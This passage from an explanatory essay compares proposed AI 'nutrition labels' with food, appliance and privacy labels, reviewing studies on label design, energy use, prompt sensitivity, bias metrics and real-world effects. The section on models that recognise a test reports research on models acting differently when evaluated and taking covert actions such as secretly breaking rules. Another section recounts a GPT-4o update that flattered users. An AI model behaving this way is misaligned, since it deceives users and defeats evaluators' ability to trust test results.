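Warnings can also change what people think of an AI without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, some a plain notice that they were interacting with AI, and others a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its effects.

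The plain notice made no detectable difference, which suggests that the mere presence of a label isn't enough. The sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, so the drop in performance trust was below their threshold. Although the warnings lowered trust, they had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

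Most of the AI studies so far measure only what people think of a system or intend to do with it. Klesel and Messer's study is stronger in this respect, because participants chose a model and then had to work with it.

### Does the name "nutrition label" change opinions?

The food comparison is also a metaphor, and ImpactBench even draws its models as cereal boxes. Calling a document a nutrition label might make its contents seem measured, wholesome or official before anyone reads them.

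Experiments on metaphor give a weak reason to expect that the look of a label changes judgement. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an imaginary city, which described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. Readers of the beast version more often proposed catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards social reform. Few readers named the metaphor as an influence.

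In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to repeat the result in four experiments with similar texts, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no overall effect of the metaphor on the policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the policy options had shifted since the original study, and reported the effect again in new experiments. They may be right, but an effect that depends on which answers people can choose from is a weak basis for predicting how one phrase at the top of an AI label will affect readers.

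*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, cites research in which people judged the fairness and trustworthiness of a decision-making system differently depending on whether it was called an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "artificial intelligence".

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word used did not significantly change how participants judged three specific driving scenarios. But those who read about "trustworthy" AI expected it to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent, a quality people normally look for in each other. Because the two groups read different guidelines, the word may not fully explain these differences.

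No published experiment seems to have compared how people judge the same facts about an AI model under the heading "AI Nutrition Facts" and under a plain heading such as "Model information". Until someone runs one, any claim that the name misleads or helps people is a guess.

### The same facts in different designs

The test for carry-over, which shows people the same facts in different designs, would also isolate the effect of appearance. One randomly assigned group might see a model's accuracy, electricity use and data policy in a plain table, another in a panel like those on cereal boxes, and a third beside a coloured energy scale. The wording and type size would have to match, and no version could include a grade that the others lacked, because a grade adds information.

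The test needs a good model and a bad one. With only a good model, a label design that raises trust in any model could look like a success. In the invented results below, people rate their trust in two models from 0 to 100.

| Design | Accurate model | Inaccurate model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Cereal-box panel | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Coloured scale | 65 | 30 | 35 |

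The cereal-box panel raises trust in both models by 10 points. It doesn't help people tell the models apart, so it would benefit a seller of bad models. The coloured scale does help, widening the difference in trust between the models from 20 points to 35. Measuring only trust in the accurate model would have made the cereal-box panel look like the better design.

The food-label study *Colour correct* combined healthy and unhealthy foods with the usual label colours, reversed colours or no colours. The reversed colours are useful because they could show whether people follow the colours even when they are wrong.

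The closest AI equivalent of this test is in Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025). She showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for data security and privacy. Each label showed one of three levels, from low to high, either in words or as a coloured graphic inspired by Nutri-Score. Every participant saw both designs.

Trust rose with the level, as it should. Labels in words produced more trust and less anxiety about the product than graphics did, but participants would pay a larger premium for a better level when a graphic showed it. Pfeuffer measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference versus no difference. The factor was about 72 million for trust and 8 for price, so the result on price is far less secure.

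In this study, the design borrowed from food labels inspired less trust than plain words did. This suggests that a familiar coloured scale doesn't automatically make a product look better.

The two designs may not have conveyed exactly the same information, although Pfeuffer described them that way in a later paper. In that paper's study, she reused the graphics to represent overall trustworthiness, covering seven criteria instead of privacy alone, and explained that this was possible because they contained no text. The labels in words would have needed rewriting. Their wording may therefore have reminded participants what the grade was about, while those who saw the graphics may have had to remember it from the introduction.

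*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) also includes a small test of the halo effect. A better grade raised people's trust in a product, their willingness to use it and the price they would pay, but did not improve their opinion of the brand. The brands were fictional and there were only 100 participants, so a better grade might still improve people's opinion of a company they know.

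In both studies, participants rated unlabelled products about as highly as products with a middle grade. A company whose product would earn the lowest grade therefore has a good reason to leave the label off, at least until buyers learn to treat a missing label as a bad sign, as de Almeida's participants seem to have done.

Pfeuffer's experiments concern privacy and general trustworthiness in household gadgets. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of labels that present the same facts about a model's accuracy or energy use in a plain table, a nutrition panel and an energy scale. Klesel and Messer recommend testing other designs for their energy label, including concrete figures instead of letters. Repeating their experiment with the words "low energy use" instead of a coloured B would show how many of the 68 people needed the EU's design to change their minds.

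## Where AI models differ from food and appliances

A label would mislead even readers who understood it perfectly if its figures didn't describe what they were getting. The first premise of the argument from food and fridges is that a standard unit and a fixed test can produce figures that describe the product. This holds fairly well for sodium in soup and electricity use in a fridge, but AI models differ from both in several ways. Some of these differences would matter much less if labels gave dates, ranges and test settings. Others come from how models work and whom they affect, and better label design can't remove them.

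### Recipes and prompts

The sugar in 100 grams of jam is the same for every buyer, but a model's answers depend on how people phrase their requests, on tools such as web search, and on settings that a user or a company can change. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of test prompts, such as their spacing and punctuation, and measured how open models' scores changed. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts. That was a small, early model, but its developer could have reported either score.

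Settings can change electricity use even more. Reasoning raises it about 30-fold on average, according to Fortune (2025), and much more for some models. The table gives the watt-hours per 1,000 queries for several models that appear in both the text-generation and the reasoning rankings of the AI Energy Score (December 2025 results).

| Model | Text generation | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
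| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,478.96 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 | 697 |

SmolLM3-3B has five stars in the text-generation ranking but only one in the reasoning ranking. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two tests. Still, a buyer who saw only the text-generation label and then used the model for reasoning could underestimate its electricity use by a factor of several hundred.

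Food varies too, and food law allows for it. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a test combines 12 units of a product, one from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases. A food counts as misbranded if the combined sample has over 20% more calories, sugars, fat or sodium than the label states, so a jam labelled as having 10 grams of sugars per serving may have up to 12. Naturally occurring fibre and protein may fall to 80% of the stated amount, but added vitamins must be present in at least the full amount.

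The same rules let the maker of a cake mix print a second column for the finished cake, if the package states what to add and how to prepare it. An AI label could copy both ideas by having one column for results with reasoning off and another for results with it on, and by giving accuracy as a range over, say, twenty phrasings of the same questions. A developer whose results ran from 62% to 81% would print both numbers.

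This would fix much of the problem for settings that the developer controls, but not for instructions that a customer adds later. The company behind a tutoring app knows the app's instructions and tools, so it could test and label the app, which is what parents are choosing anyway. Even then, a range would be less reliable than the tolerance for jam, because food scientists know roughly how much jam varies, but nobody can set a similar limit for prompts that people haven't written yet.

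### Equal light, unequal answers

Klesel and Messer, who put a letter grade for energy in a chatbot menu, use light bulbs to explain another difference. A buyer who wants 1,000 lumens can get them from an incandescent bulb that draws about 75 watts or an LED that draws about 11, so choosing the lower wattage doesn't mean giving up any light.

Their AI example compares two sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The version with 175 billion parameters scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the version with 2.7 billion scored 25.9%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Switching to the small version for such questions would save electricity, but the answers would be hardly better than chance. Klesel and Messer point out that most users cannot judge how large a difference in performance is.

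The lumen is partly a convention, though. Bulbs emit light of many wavelengths, and the eye is more sensitive to green than to deep red or violet. In 1924 the International Commission on Illumination agreed on a curve that weights each wavelength by how bright it looks to an average observer, and the lumen still depends on that curve. AI researchers could likewise agree on a unit of useful output, but people's uses for AI vary much more than their eyes do. A lawyer and a novelist need the same light to read by, but they could reasonably disagree about which of two chatbots gives more useful answers.

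Chatbot answers vary in length, and the length can change which model uses less energy per query. Hugging Face measured the electricity that seven models used per query with their answers capped at different lengths. At 25 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B used 1.84 watt-hours and Microsoft's Phi-4 used 4.03. At 100 tokens, GPT-OSS used 8.31 and Phi-4 used 7.93. Doubling the portions of two foods can't change which has more sugar, because it doubles the sugar in both. An energy label for a chatbot therefore needs to give figures for short and long answers, or at least state the length used in the test.

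### The text generator with the lowest energy use

DistilGPT2 used the least electricity in the AI Energy Score's first text-generation ranking, in February 2025. It used 1.31 watt-hours per 1,000 queries and earned five stars, and it still had the lowest figure after the project added new models in December. Llama 3.1 8B, a much more capable model from Meta, used 17.38 watt-hours, about 13 times as much, and got three stars.

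DistilGPT2 is a very weak model. It has 82 million parameters and is a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In the sample outputs on its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, one continuation of "Hello, I'm a language model," just repeats the phrase. The card also lists a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text, of 21.1. This means that DistilGPT2 was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens. The smallest GPT-2, itself weak by today's standards, scored 16.3. The card repeats OpenAI's warning that such models don't distinguish fact from fiction and are unsuitable for uses that require the text to be true.

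DistilGPT2's rating correctly reflects its low electricity use, which might suit someone experimenting with text generation on an old laptop. But "efficiency" is the wrong word for what the stars measure. The European Union's 2017 law on energy labels defines energy efficiency as the ratio of output (performance, a service, goods or energy) to energy input. Watt-hours per query measures only the input.

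### Energy per solved task

For work that either succeeds or fails, a label could include the output by dividing the energy for one attempt by the share of attempts that succeed:

energy per solved task = energy per attempt / success rate

The table compares two invented models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per attempt | 1 Wh | 2 Wh |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Attempts per solved task | 1 / 0.4 = 2.50 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 |
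| Energy per solved task | 2.50 Wh | 2.22 Wh |

The small model uses less electricity per query than the large one, but more per solved task. It would need a success rate above 45% to use less per solved task.

The calculation assumes that users retry until the model succeeds, and that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If the small model fails on the same hard tasks every time, retrying them only wastes electricity. Users must also check each attempt to notice failures, which takes 2.5 checks per solved task with the small model and 1.11 with the large one. A person's time will usually cost more than the electricity.

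Such a label suits tasks with a clear standard of success, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, or speech recognition, where researchers can compare each transcript with the words in the recording. The speech models in the AI Energy Score use between 0.62 and 86.68 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, so buyers would learn much more from a figure per correct transcript than from stars. One label per task would solve much of the problem with units, but it wouldn't help with condolence letters or career advice, where people don't agree on what counts as success.

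### New versions under old names

A food manufacturer that changes a recipe can change the label on the next batch, but an AI company can change a model overnight for everyone who uses it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and praise bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a sycophancy grade from 24 April would have been wrong the next day without any change of name to alert users. OpenAI later admitted that its checks before release had not specifically tracked sycophancy.

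EU appliance law already deals with this problem. Under a 2017 law, a product counts as a new model if changes to it affect its label. If a software update would worsen the label values of an appliance already in someone's home, the supplier must explain the change and get the customer's explicit consent. The customer must be able to refuse without unnecessarily losing functions.

The same approach could work for AI. A label could name an exact version and its test date, and expire when the company replaces that version. Many developers already offer programmers fixed, dated versions, although ordinary chatbot users generally get whatever is current. The sample contract in the AI Energy Score's documentation partly does this by requiring a supplier to tell the buyer if it materially changes a system's energy efficiency. Retesting would cost money, but an automated benchmark such as ImpactBench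 could run again after every major update. A right to refuse an update would be harder to copy, because an old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixes.

A date helps only if readers can also compare results from different dates. In the December 2025 ranking, Falcon-7B used 15.88 watt-hours and had three stars, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, in the same size class, used 18.42 and had five. A buyer who relied on the stars would have picked the model that used more electricity. The project had tested Falcon-7B in February and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in December, and it seems to have rated each batch separately instead of recalculating the stars for all models.

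### A vacuum cleaner without dust

EU judges have struck down an energy label because its test was too unlike real use. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry an energy label based on laboratory tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, a British maker of bagless cleaners, took the European Commission to court. It argued that a cleaner can lose suction and use more electricity as it fills with dust, and that testing cleaners empty gave manufacturers no reason to prevent this. The Commission replied that only testing them empty gave comparable results between laboratories.

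Dyson lost in 2015, won an appeal in 2017 and got the label annulled in November 2018. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union based its decision on the law's promise to inform buyers about consumption "during use". The test therefore had to come as close as possible to actual use, which required both some dust in the receptacle and scientifically valid results. The test used an empty receptacle, so it failed the first condition, and the judges did not decide whether it met the second. If no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could propose a change to the law. The court annulled the whole label because its figures depended on the test.

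Dust in the receptacle seems to have mattered less than Dyson's victory suggests. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) describes a draft plan to bring the label back that included tests with a partly filled receptacle. An industry association found that this lowered the share of dust picked up from carpet by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and the German consumer group Stiftung Warentest found a similarly small drop. The type of debris made a larger difference. On carpet, cleaners picked up about 55% of small objects, some 15 percentage points less than with dust. These figures are averages for cleaning performance, so they don't settle Dyson's complaint about electricity, and a badly designed cleaner could lose far more suction than the average.

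The vacuum cleaner case suggests that people can't easily guess which unrealistic part of a test will distort the result. To find out, they have to run both the unrealistic test and a realistic one. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford did this for chatbots in a 2025 study of ten medical scenarios. Three AI models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the models. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answers.

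Newer models may get more information from their users, but a medical benchmark without patients would not show this. A label could report results with real users next to results for the model alone. Such tests are slow and expensive, which is a problem when a company replaces its model every few months. Appliance testing involves a similar tension, and under the European Union's 2017 law, tests should reflect real use as far as reliable and repeatable laboratory work allows.

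### Models that recognise a test

Soup has the same amount of sodium in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but a language model can find clues in a prompt that the situation is artificial, and may respond differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several AI models to tell tests from real use in prompts and conversations from 61 datasets. If one item of each kind were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

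Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, in models that write out their reasoning before acting. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. A label based on ordinary tests could therefore make such a model look more honest than it would be in actual use.

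The European Union bans appliances designed to perform differently in tests. That ban would be hard to copy for AI, because a language model can learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. An AI rule would have to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, regardless of what the developer intended.

Testers can disguise their tests, as ImpactBench tried to do with more convincing simulated users, or build them from real conversations. They can also report how often a model's responses mention being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. That figure would be worth printing on a label, but a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Progress requires better tests and monitoring of models in real use, because adding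 a line or a wider range to the label wouldn't be enough.

### Daily values for flattery and bias

The percent Daily Value for sodium is based on the FDA's reference amount of 2,300 milligrams a day. People can add up the percentages from the foods they eat. For example, someone who takes in 37% at lunch has 63% left for the rest of the day.

Researchers can measure a model's flattery, for example as the percentage of users' false statements that it endorses. But nobody has established how much flattery a person can take before it does harm, or whether flattery from two chatbots adds up the way sodium from two soups does. The least agreeable model is also not necessarily the best, since users are often right and a chatbot that always contradicted them would be useless.

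People compare fridges by kilowatt-hours even though electricity use has no daily limit. They could compare AI models by sycophancy rate in the same way, provided that every developer used the same test. But a table of these rates could not show percentages of a safe amount, because sycophancy has no daily limit either. Letter grades would also be risky, because readers could take a C for sycophancy as a judgement about safety, which they would not do with a fridge's C for electricity use.

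Bias is harder still, because people disagree about what to measure. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to miss repayments, and the applicants belong to two groups that would miss repayments at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would miss repayments | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
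| Share of flags that are correct | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Share of bad risks found | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Share of good risks wrongly flagged | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

Lending software can make flags that are equally reliable for two groups and find the same share of bad risks in each. Even so, a borrower who would repay can be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no imperfect predictor can make flags equally reliable for both groups and also give them the same rates of wrong flags and missed risks. A single "bias" row on a label would hide the choice between these definitions of fairness.

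Regulators can still make that choice for a particular use. In 1978 U.S. federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives employers and courts a common reference. A label for hiring software could use it, but a label for a general chatbot would require many such choices. The label's designer should not make them alone, because they belong to legislators and the public.

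### People who never see the label

Most shoppers buy food for themselves or their families, so whoever reads the label usually has a reason to care what is in the food. AI often affects people who had no part in choosing it. An employer may pick a model to screen job applications because it is fast and cheap, and a rejected applicant never sees the label. The model's accuracy for different groups may matter more to the applicant than to the employer.

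Food and appliances also affect people who neither chose the product nor saw its label. The Code of Federal Regulations largely exempts food served for immediate consumption in restaurants, schools, hospitals and airlines from nutrition labelling, so many people eat meals that somebody else chose and never see a label. A fridge's electricity use also adds to pollution that affects the neighbours. But the fridge's owner pays for that electricity, and so has some reason to choose an efficient model, which also pollutes less. An employer may lose nothing when its software rejects someone who would have done the job well.

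A label could even help someone who wants to cause harm. If it gave a model a low grade for how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, a school could use the grade to avoid that model, but a fraudster could use it to find a model more likely to help write scam messages. Fraudsters can test models themselves, so this is a weak reason to keep the grade secret. Still, informing the person who chooses a model won't always protect the people it affects.

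Employers could show applicants the label for the software that will assess them, which would help if applicants could also challenge a decision or ask for a human review. Otherwise, a better label would only tell them how likely the software was to misjudge them. Protecting people who can't choose the software requires rules that apply whatever the buyer prefers, such as a minimum accuracy or liability for wrongful rejections.

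## What food, appliance and app privacy labels have achieved

A label can't protect a job applicant who never sees it, but it might still improve the products that employers can buy. Food, appliance and app privacy labels have existed long enough for researchers to study whether they change what people buy, whether they change what makers sell, and whether the declared figures are true. A label can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

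### Small changes in what people buy

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. On average, food labels cut people's energy intake by 6.6% and their total fat intake by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable consumption by 13.5%. The energy figure is based on 31 results, but the vegetable figure is based on only five. The team searched for studies in 2014, before Nutri-Score or Chile's warning labels existed.

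Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, reports a smaller effect in *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* (2025). This review covers only calorie labels, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the other review's. In 16 randomised studies, people who saw the labels picked meals with 1.8% less energy, or 589 kilocalories instead of 600. They may also have eaten about 35 kilocalories less, but Cochrane has little confidence in that result because most studies of eating were short laboratory experiments. The 1.8% figure is the safer guide to how calorie labels affect what people order or buy.

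The best test of front-of-pack labels took place in French supermarkets in autumn 2016, when four designs were competing for official approval. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) report it in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. Researchers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 randomly chosen shops, ten for each design, and left 20 more shops without stickers. The products were fresh prepared foods such as pizza, pastries, breads and canned meals. Using loyalty card data on nearly 1.7 million purchases, the researchers compared what each shopper bought during the trial with what they had bought in the same weeks of the previous year.

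Interviewers also asked shoppers in some of the stores to rank three foods by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers used the nutrition table on the back of the pack. During the trial, those in the labelled stores used the new labels. In the table below, a fall in the basket score means that shoppers bought healthier food.

| Label | Noticed it | Correct ranking before | Correct ranking during | Change in basket score |
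|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score (one letter) | 48% | 56% | 89% | −0.142 |
| SENS (one coloured pyramid) | 46% | 65% | 79% | −0.062 |
| Nutri-Couleurs (a colour for each nutrient) | 31% | 61% | 28% | −0.115 |
| Nutri-Repère (bars showing shares of a daily amount) | 37% | 61% | 21% | −0.024 |
| No label | – | 55% | 52% | – |

Nutri-Score did best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%, but that was only about two more purchases per 100 people in each food category, up from about 14. Purchases of less healthy products didn't fall. The average basket improved by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the shoppers interviewed could use the letter correctly once somebody pointed it out, but few changed what they bought.

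The ranking test gave Nutri-Score an advantage, because the order counted as correct came from the British scoring system on which Nutri-Score is based. Nutri-Couleurs and Nutri-Repère also show amounts per portion, while the British system scores foods per 100 grams. Even so, the result is awkward for designers of fact panels, because shoppers ranked foods less accurately with Nutri-Repère, the closest of the four to a fact panel, than with the small print on the back.

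Nutri-Score had had a much larger effect in a laboratory experiment. Paolo Crosetto and colleagues asked people to shop from a catalogue of 290 products, first without labels and then with labels on every product. Participants had to buy some of what they chose. Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points, nearly 19 times as much as in the shops. Across the four labels, the effect was on average 17 times as large in the laboratory. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: the laboratory shoppers knew that researchers were watching them, had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, and made only two shopping trips, so the novelty had no time to wear off.

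Klesel and Messer's experiment with an energy letter in a chatbot menu is more like the catalogue than the supermarket. Nobody knows whether the effect would shrink 17-fold in ordinary use, but a large drop would not be surprising.

The supermarket effect came mostly from fresh prepared foods, where products differ most in nutritional quality. Nutri-Score had no measurable effect for breads, which differ little. With only four categories, this pattern is weak, but it makes sense because shoppers can't use a label to choose a better product if the store doesn't sell one.

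### Who tests the label

Many of the studies that favour Nutri-Score come from its developers, and some of those against it come from people with ties to the food industry. In 2024 Peters and Verhagen sorted the published studies by who wrote them. According to the Dutch Dairy Association (NZO), which employs Peters, authors connected with the developers produced 56 studies, 52 of them favourable. Of 49 studies by other authors, 61% were unfavourable. Peters and Verhagen called this publication bias and asked the European Food Safety Authority to assess the label.

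Garde, Gokani and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking front-of-pack nutrition labelling research*, replied that the count was unreliable. They found at least 12 favourable papers that Peters and Verhagen had listed as neutral or unfavourable, and one paper listed twice with different verdicts. Peters and Verhagen also did not explain how they decided which papers were favourable. At least 14 of the 37 pieces classed as unfavourable had ties to the food industry. The clients of Verhagen's consultancy include European sugar manufacturers, yet neither he nor Peters declared a conflict of interest.

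After citing the review in an article, the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* published a *Corrigendum* (2024) advising readers to treat the review with caution because of the possible conflict of interest. Peters and Verhagen have stood by their conclusion in a response to Nutri-Score's developers. Their critics aren't neutral either, since one of Garde's co-authors, Stéphane Besançon, had led a rival review that classed 83% of papers as favourable.

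Researchers' affiliations don't show whether the label works. Its developers may report better results because they leave disappointing ones unpublished, or because they mostly test whether people understand the label, which is what it does best. Counting favourable studies also ignores the size of the effect, so a 2.5% improvement counts the same as a 25% one.

The supermarket trial is a better guide, because the health ministry published its protocol months before the stickers went on. The trial found a small benefit, which both sides can cite. It tested Nutri-Score in real supermarkets, though not across a shop's complete range, so NZO's statement that no study has tested the label in a real supermarket is too broad. A more recent review, *Beyond Nutrient Profiling* (Demarquoy, 2026), similarly concludes that Nutri-Score can bring "modest improvements in purchasing decisions".

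Forecasts of labels' health benefits depend heavily on the evidence used. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025) models the effect of labelling every packaged food in England. It assumes traffic-light labels would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5% and warnings by 12.9%, figures from a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. It also assumes the effect would never fade, because there is no evidence either way. These labels are stronger than a plain calorie count, but 12.9% is about seven times the reduction Cochrane found for calorie labels.

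AI labels will face the same problem of being tested by people with a stake in the results. So far the Dortmund group has interviewed people about its own labels, and no independent researchers have run a trial in which buyers spent their own money.

### What changed in Chile

Chile's black octagons are required by law, and the record there is much more impressive. *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) followed the purchases of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019. It compared what they bought with what they were projected to buy if earlier trends had continued. In the law's third year, households bought less than projected from products high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories: 36.8% less sugar, 21.9% less sodium and 23.0% less energy, a drop of about 52 kilocalories per person per day. The changes were similar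 in poorer and richer households.

Some of that drop came from products changing category. If a manufacturer cut a yogurt's sugar to just below the limit, all the yogurt's remaining sugar moved from the "high in" total to the total for other products, which rose.

The law that required the warnings also banned marketing these products to children and selling them in schools, and from 2018 it kept their advertisements off television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Taillie and colleagues did not compare the results with those of a similar country without the law, and they report that some results changed when they projected from a shorter period. The law as a whole probably cut purchases substantially, but the share due to the warnings is unknown.

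*Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of manufacturers changing their recipes from the effect of buyers changing their choices. It uses each drink's sugar content in each period to estimate how much sugar people would have bought if recipes had changed but choices had not, and if choices had changed but recipes had not. Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before the law to 13.2 grams in its first two years and 11.2 grams in the third.

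In the first two years, recipe changes to existing drinks accounted for 1.1 grams of the 3.9-gram fall, and people buying smaller amounts accounted for 1.2 grams. In the third year buyers did most of the work. Switching to other drinks accounted for 1.1 grams of the further 2.0-gram fall and buying less for 0.8 grams, while new recipes contributed only 0.3 grams. (The parts don't add up exactly, because a drink can lose sugar and gain buyers at the same time.)

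Manufacturers can apparently reformulate products quickly and then run out of easy changes, but few reformulated at all. In the first phase, only 14% of the high-sugar drinks that stayed on sale had their sugar cut by more than a fifth, so the reformulated ones must have been big sellers. Buyers were still responding in the third year, which is encouraging because they could easily have stopped noticing the octagons by then. However, the limits had just become stricter and the daytime advertising ban had just begun, so we can't tell from that year how long an unchanged label would keep working.

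### Makers change what the label counts

The largest effect in the meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues was on manufacturers. Labelling was associated with an average fall of 64.3% in the artificial trans fat in products, based on three studies, and 8.9% in sodium, based on four. The plausible range for the sodium figure is 0.6% to 17.3%.

Trans fat was unusually easy to remove. It comes mainly from partly hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers could replace with other fats, and hardly any shoppers wanted it. Salt is harder to remove because it affects taste and helps preserve food. Trans fat is also a rare case in which researchers could measure the result in people's bodies. The United States required the Nutrition Facts panel to list trans fat from 2006, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that its level in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between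 2000 and 2009. New York and some other places restricted trans fat in restaurants during those years, so not all of the decline can be attributed to the label.

On the same panel, a rounding rule can make an accurate label misleading. American manufacturers may declare 0 grams of trans fat if a serving contains less than half a gram. Someone who eats three servings with 0.45 grams each takes in 1.35 grams from a food labelled as having none.

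Manufacturers seem to change mostly what the label counts. Peru's warning octagons cover sugar, sodium and saturated fat but not calories. According to a study described in *A scoping review of assessment of front-of-pack labeling policy implementation and response* (2025), sugar in Peruvian products fell by 36.7% after the warnings took effect, but calories fell by only 3.4%. In Mexico, where labels also carry a notice about sweeteners, the share of products containing sweeteners fell by up to 29 percentage points. An AI label that graded electricity use but left out accuracy could similarly lead developers to neglect accuracy.

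Graded labels also tempt manufacturers to improve a product only enough to reach the next grade. *Using the Nutri-Score to visualise food reformulation in Germany* (2025) compared breakfast cereals before and after Nutri-Score's introduction there. Few recipes had improved much, but those that had changed often landed just inside the next better class, especially children's cereals. The researchers caution that they applied the stricter 2023 formula to products designed under the older one, but a French study that used the older formula found a similar pattern.

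The wider evidence on reformulation is uneven. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) found 39 studies, more than half of them about Australia and New Zealand. Most researchers rely on the information manufacturers print on the packet, which may be wrong. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law*, a study of Chilean products from 2013 to 2019, reports compliance of around 70% to 80% with the country's labelling rules. The sugar content of Chilean foods may therefore have fallen by less than their labels showed.

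Many manufacturers leave voluntary labels off products that qualify for them. A study in the same scoping review found that Thailand's Healthier Choice logo appeared on 10.7% of products after five years, and on only 39.5% of those that qualified.

### How fridges filled the top classes

The EU energy label took effect in every member state at about the same time, so economists have no similar market without the label for comparison. Sales did shift towards higher ratings. The European Commission reported that about two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, and more than 90% of those sold in 2017 were A+ or better.

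Part of that shift was compulsory, because from July 2012 the EU's minimum standards kept most new fridges rated below A+ off the market. By 2017, an A+ fridge was often the least efficient one in the shop. Sales surveys therefore can't separate the label's effect from the ban's.

Randomised trials in shops tested only whether adding running costs to the EU label changes what people buy. In a Norwegian electrical chain, Steffen Kallbekken and colleagues found that a lifetime cost figure combined with staff training cut the average energy use of the tumble dryers sold by 4.9%, but made no clear difference for fridge-freezers. A British trial with the department store John Lewis found a 0.7% reduction for washer-dryers and none for washing machines or tumble dryers. These results don't measure the effect of the EU label itself, because shoppers in the comparison groups saw it too. They suggest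 that better information alone changes appliance purchases about as little as it changes grocery purchases.

Manufacturers probably responded more strongly. In a 1999 American study covering decades of air conditioners and water heaters, Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found that manufacturers improved efficiency more in response to rising energy prices once labels were compulsory. A label makes an efficient design easier to sell, so developing one is more likely to be profitable.

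The class boundaries then determine how much engineering is worth doing. The fridge-freezer from the first worked example uses 219 kWh a year and gets an E. If its maker cut this to 198 kWh, the index would fall from 90.0 to 81.4, which is still an E. Cutting another 4 kWh would earn a D, even though the first 21 kWh would save the household more money. A manufacturer with a fridge just inside a class has little reason to improve it further unless the fridge can reach the next class.

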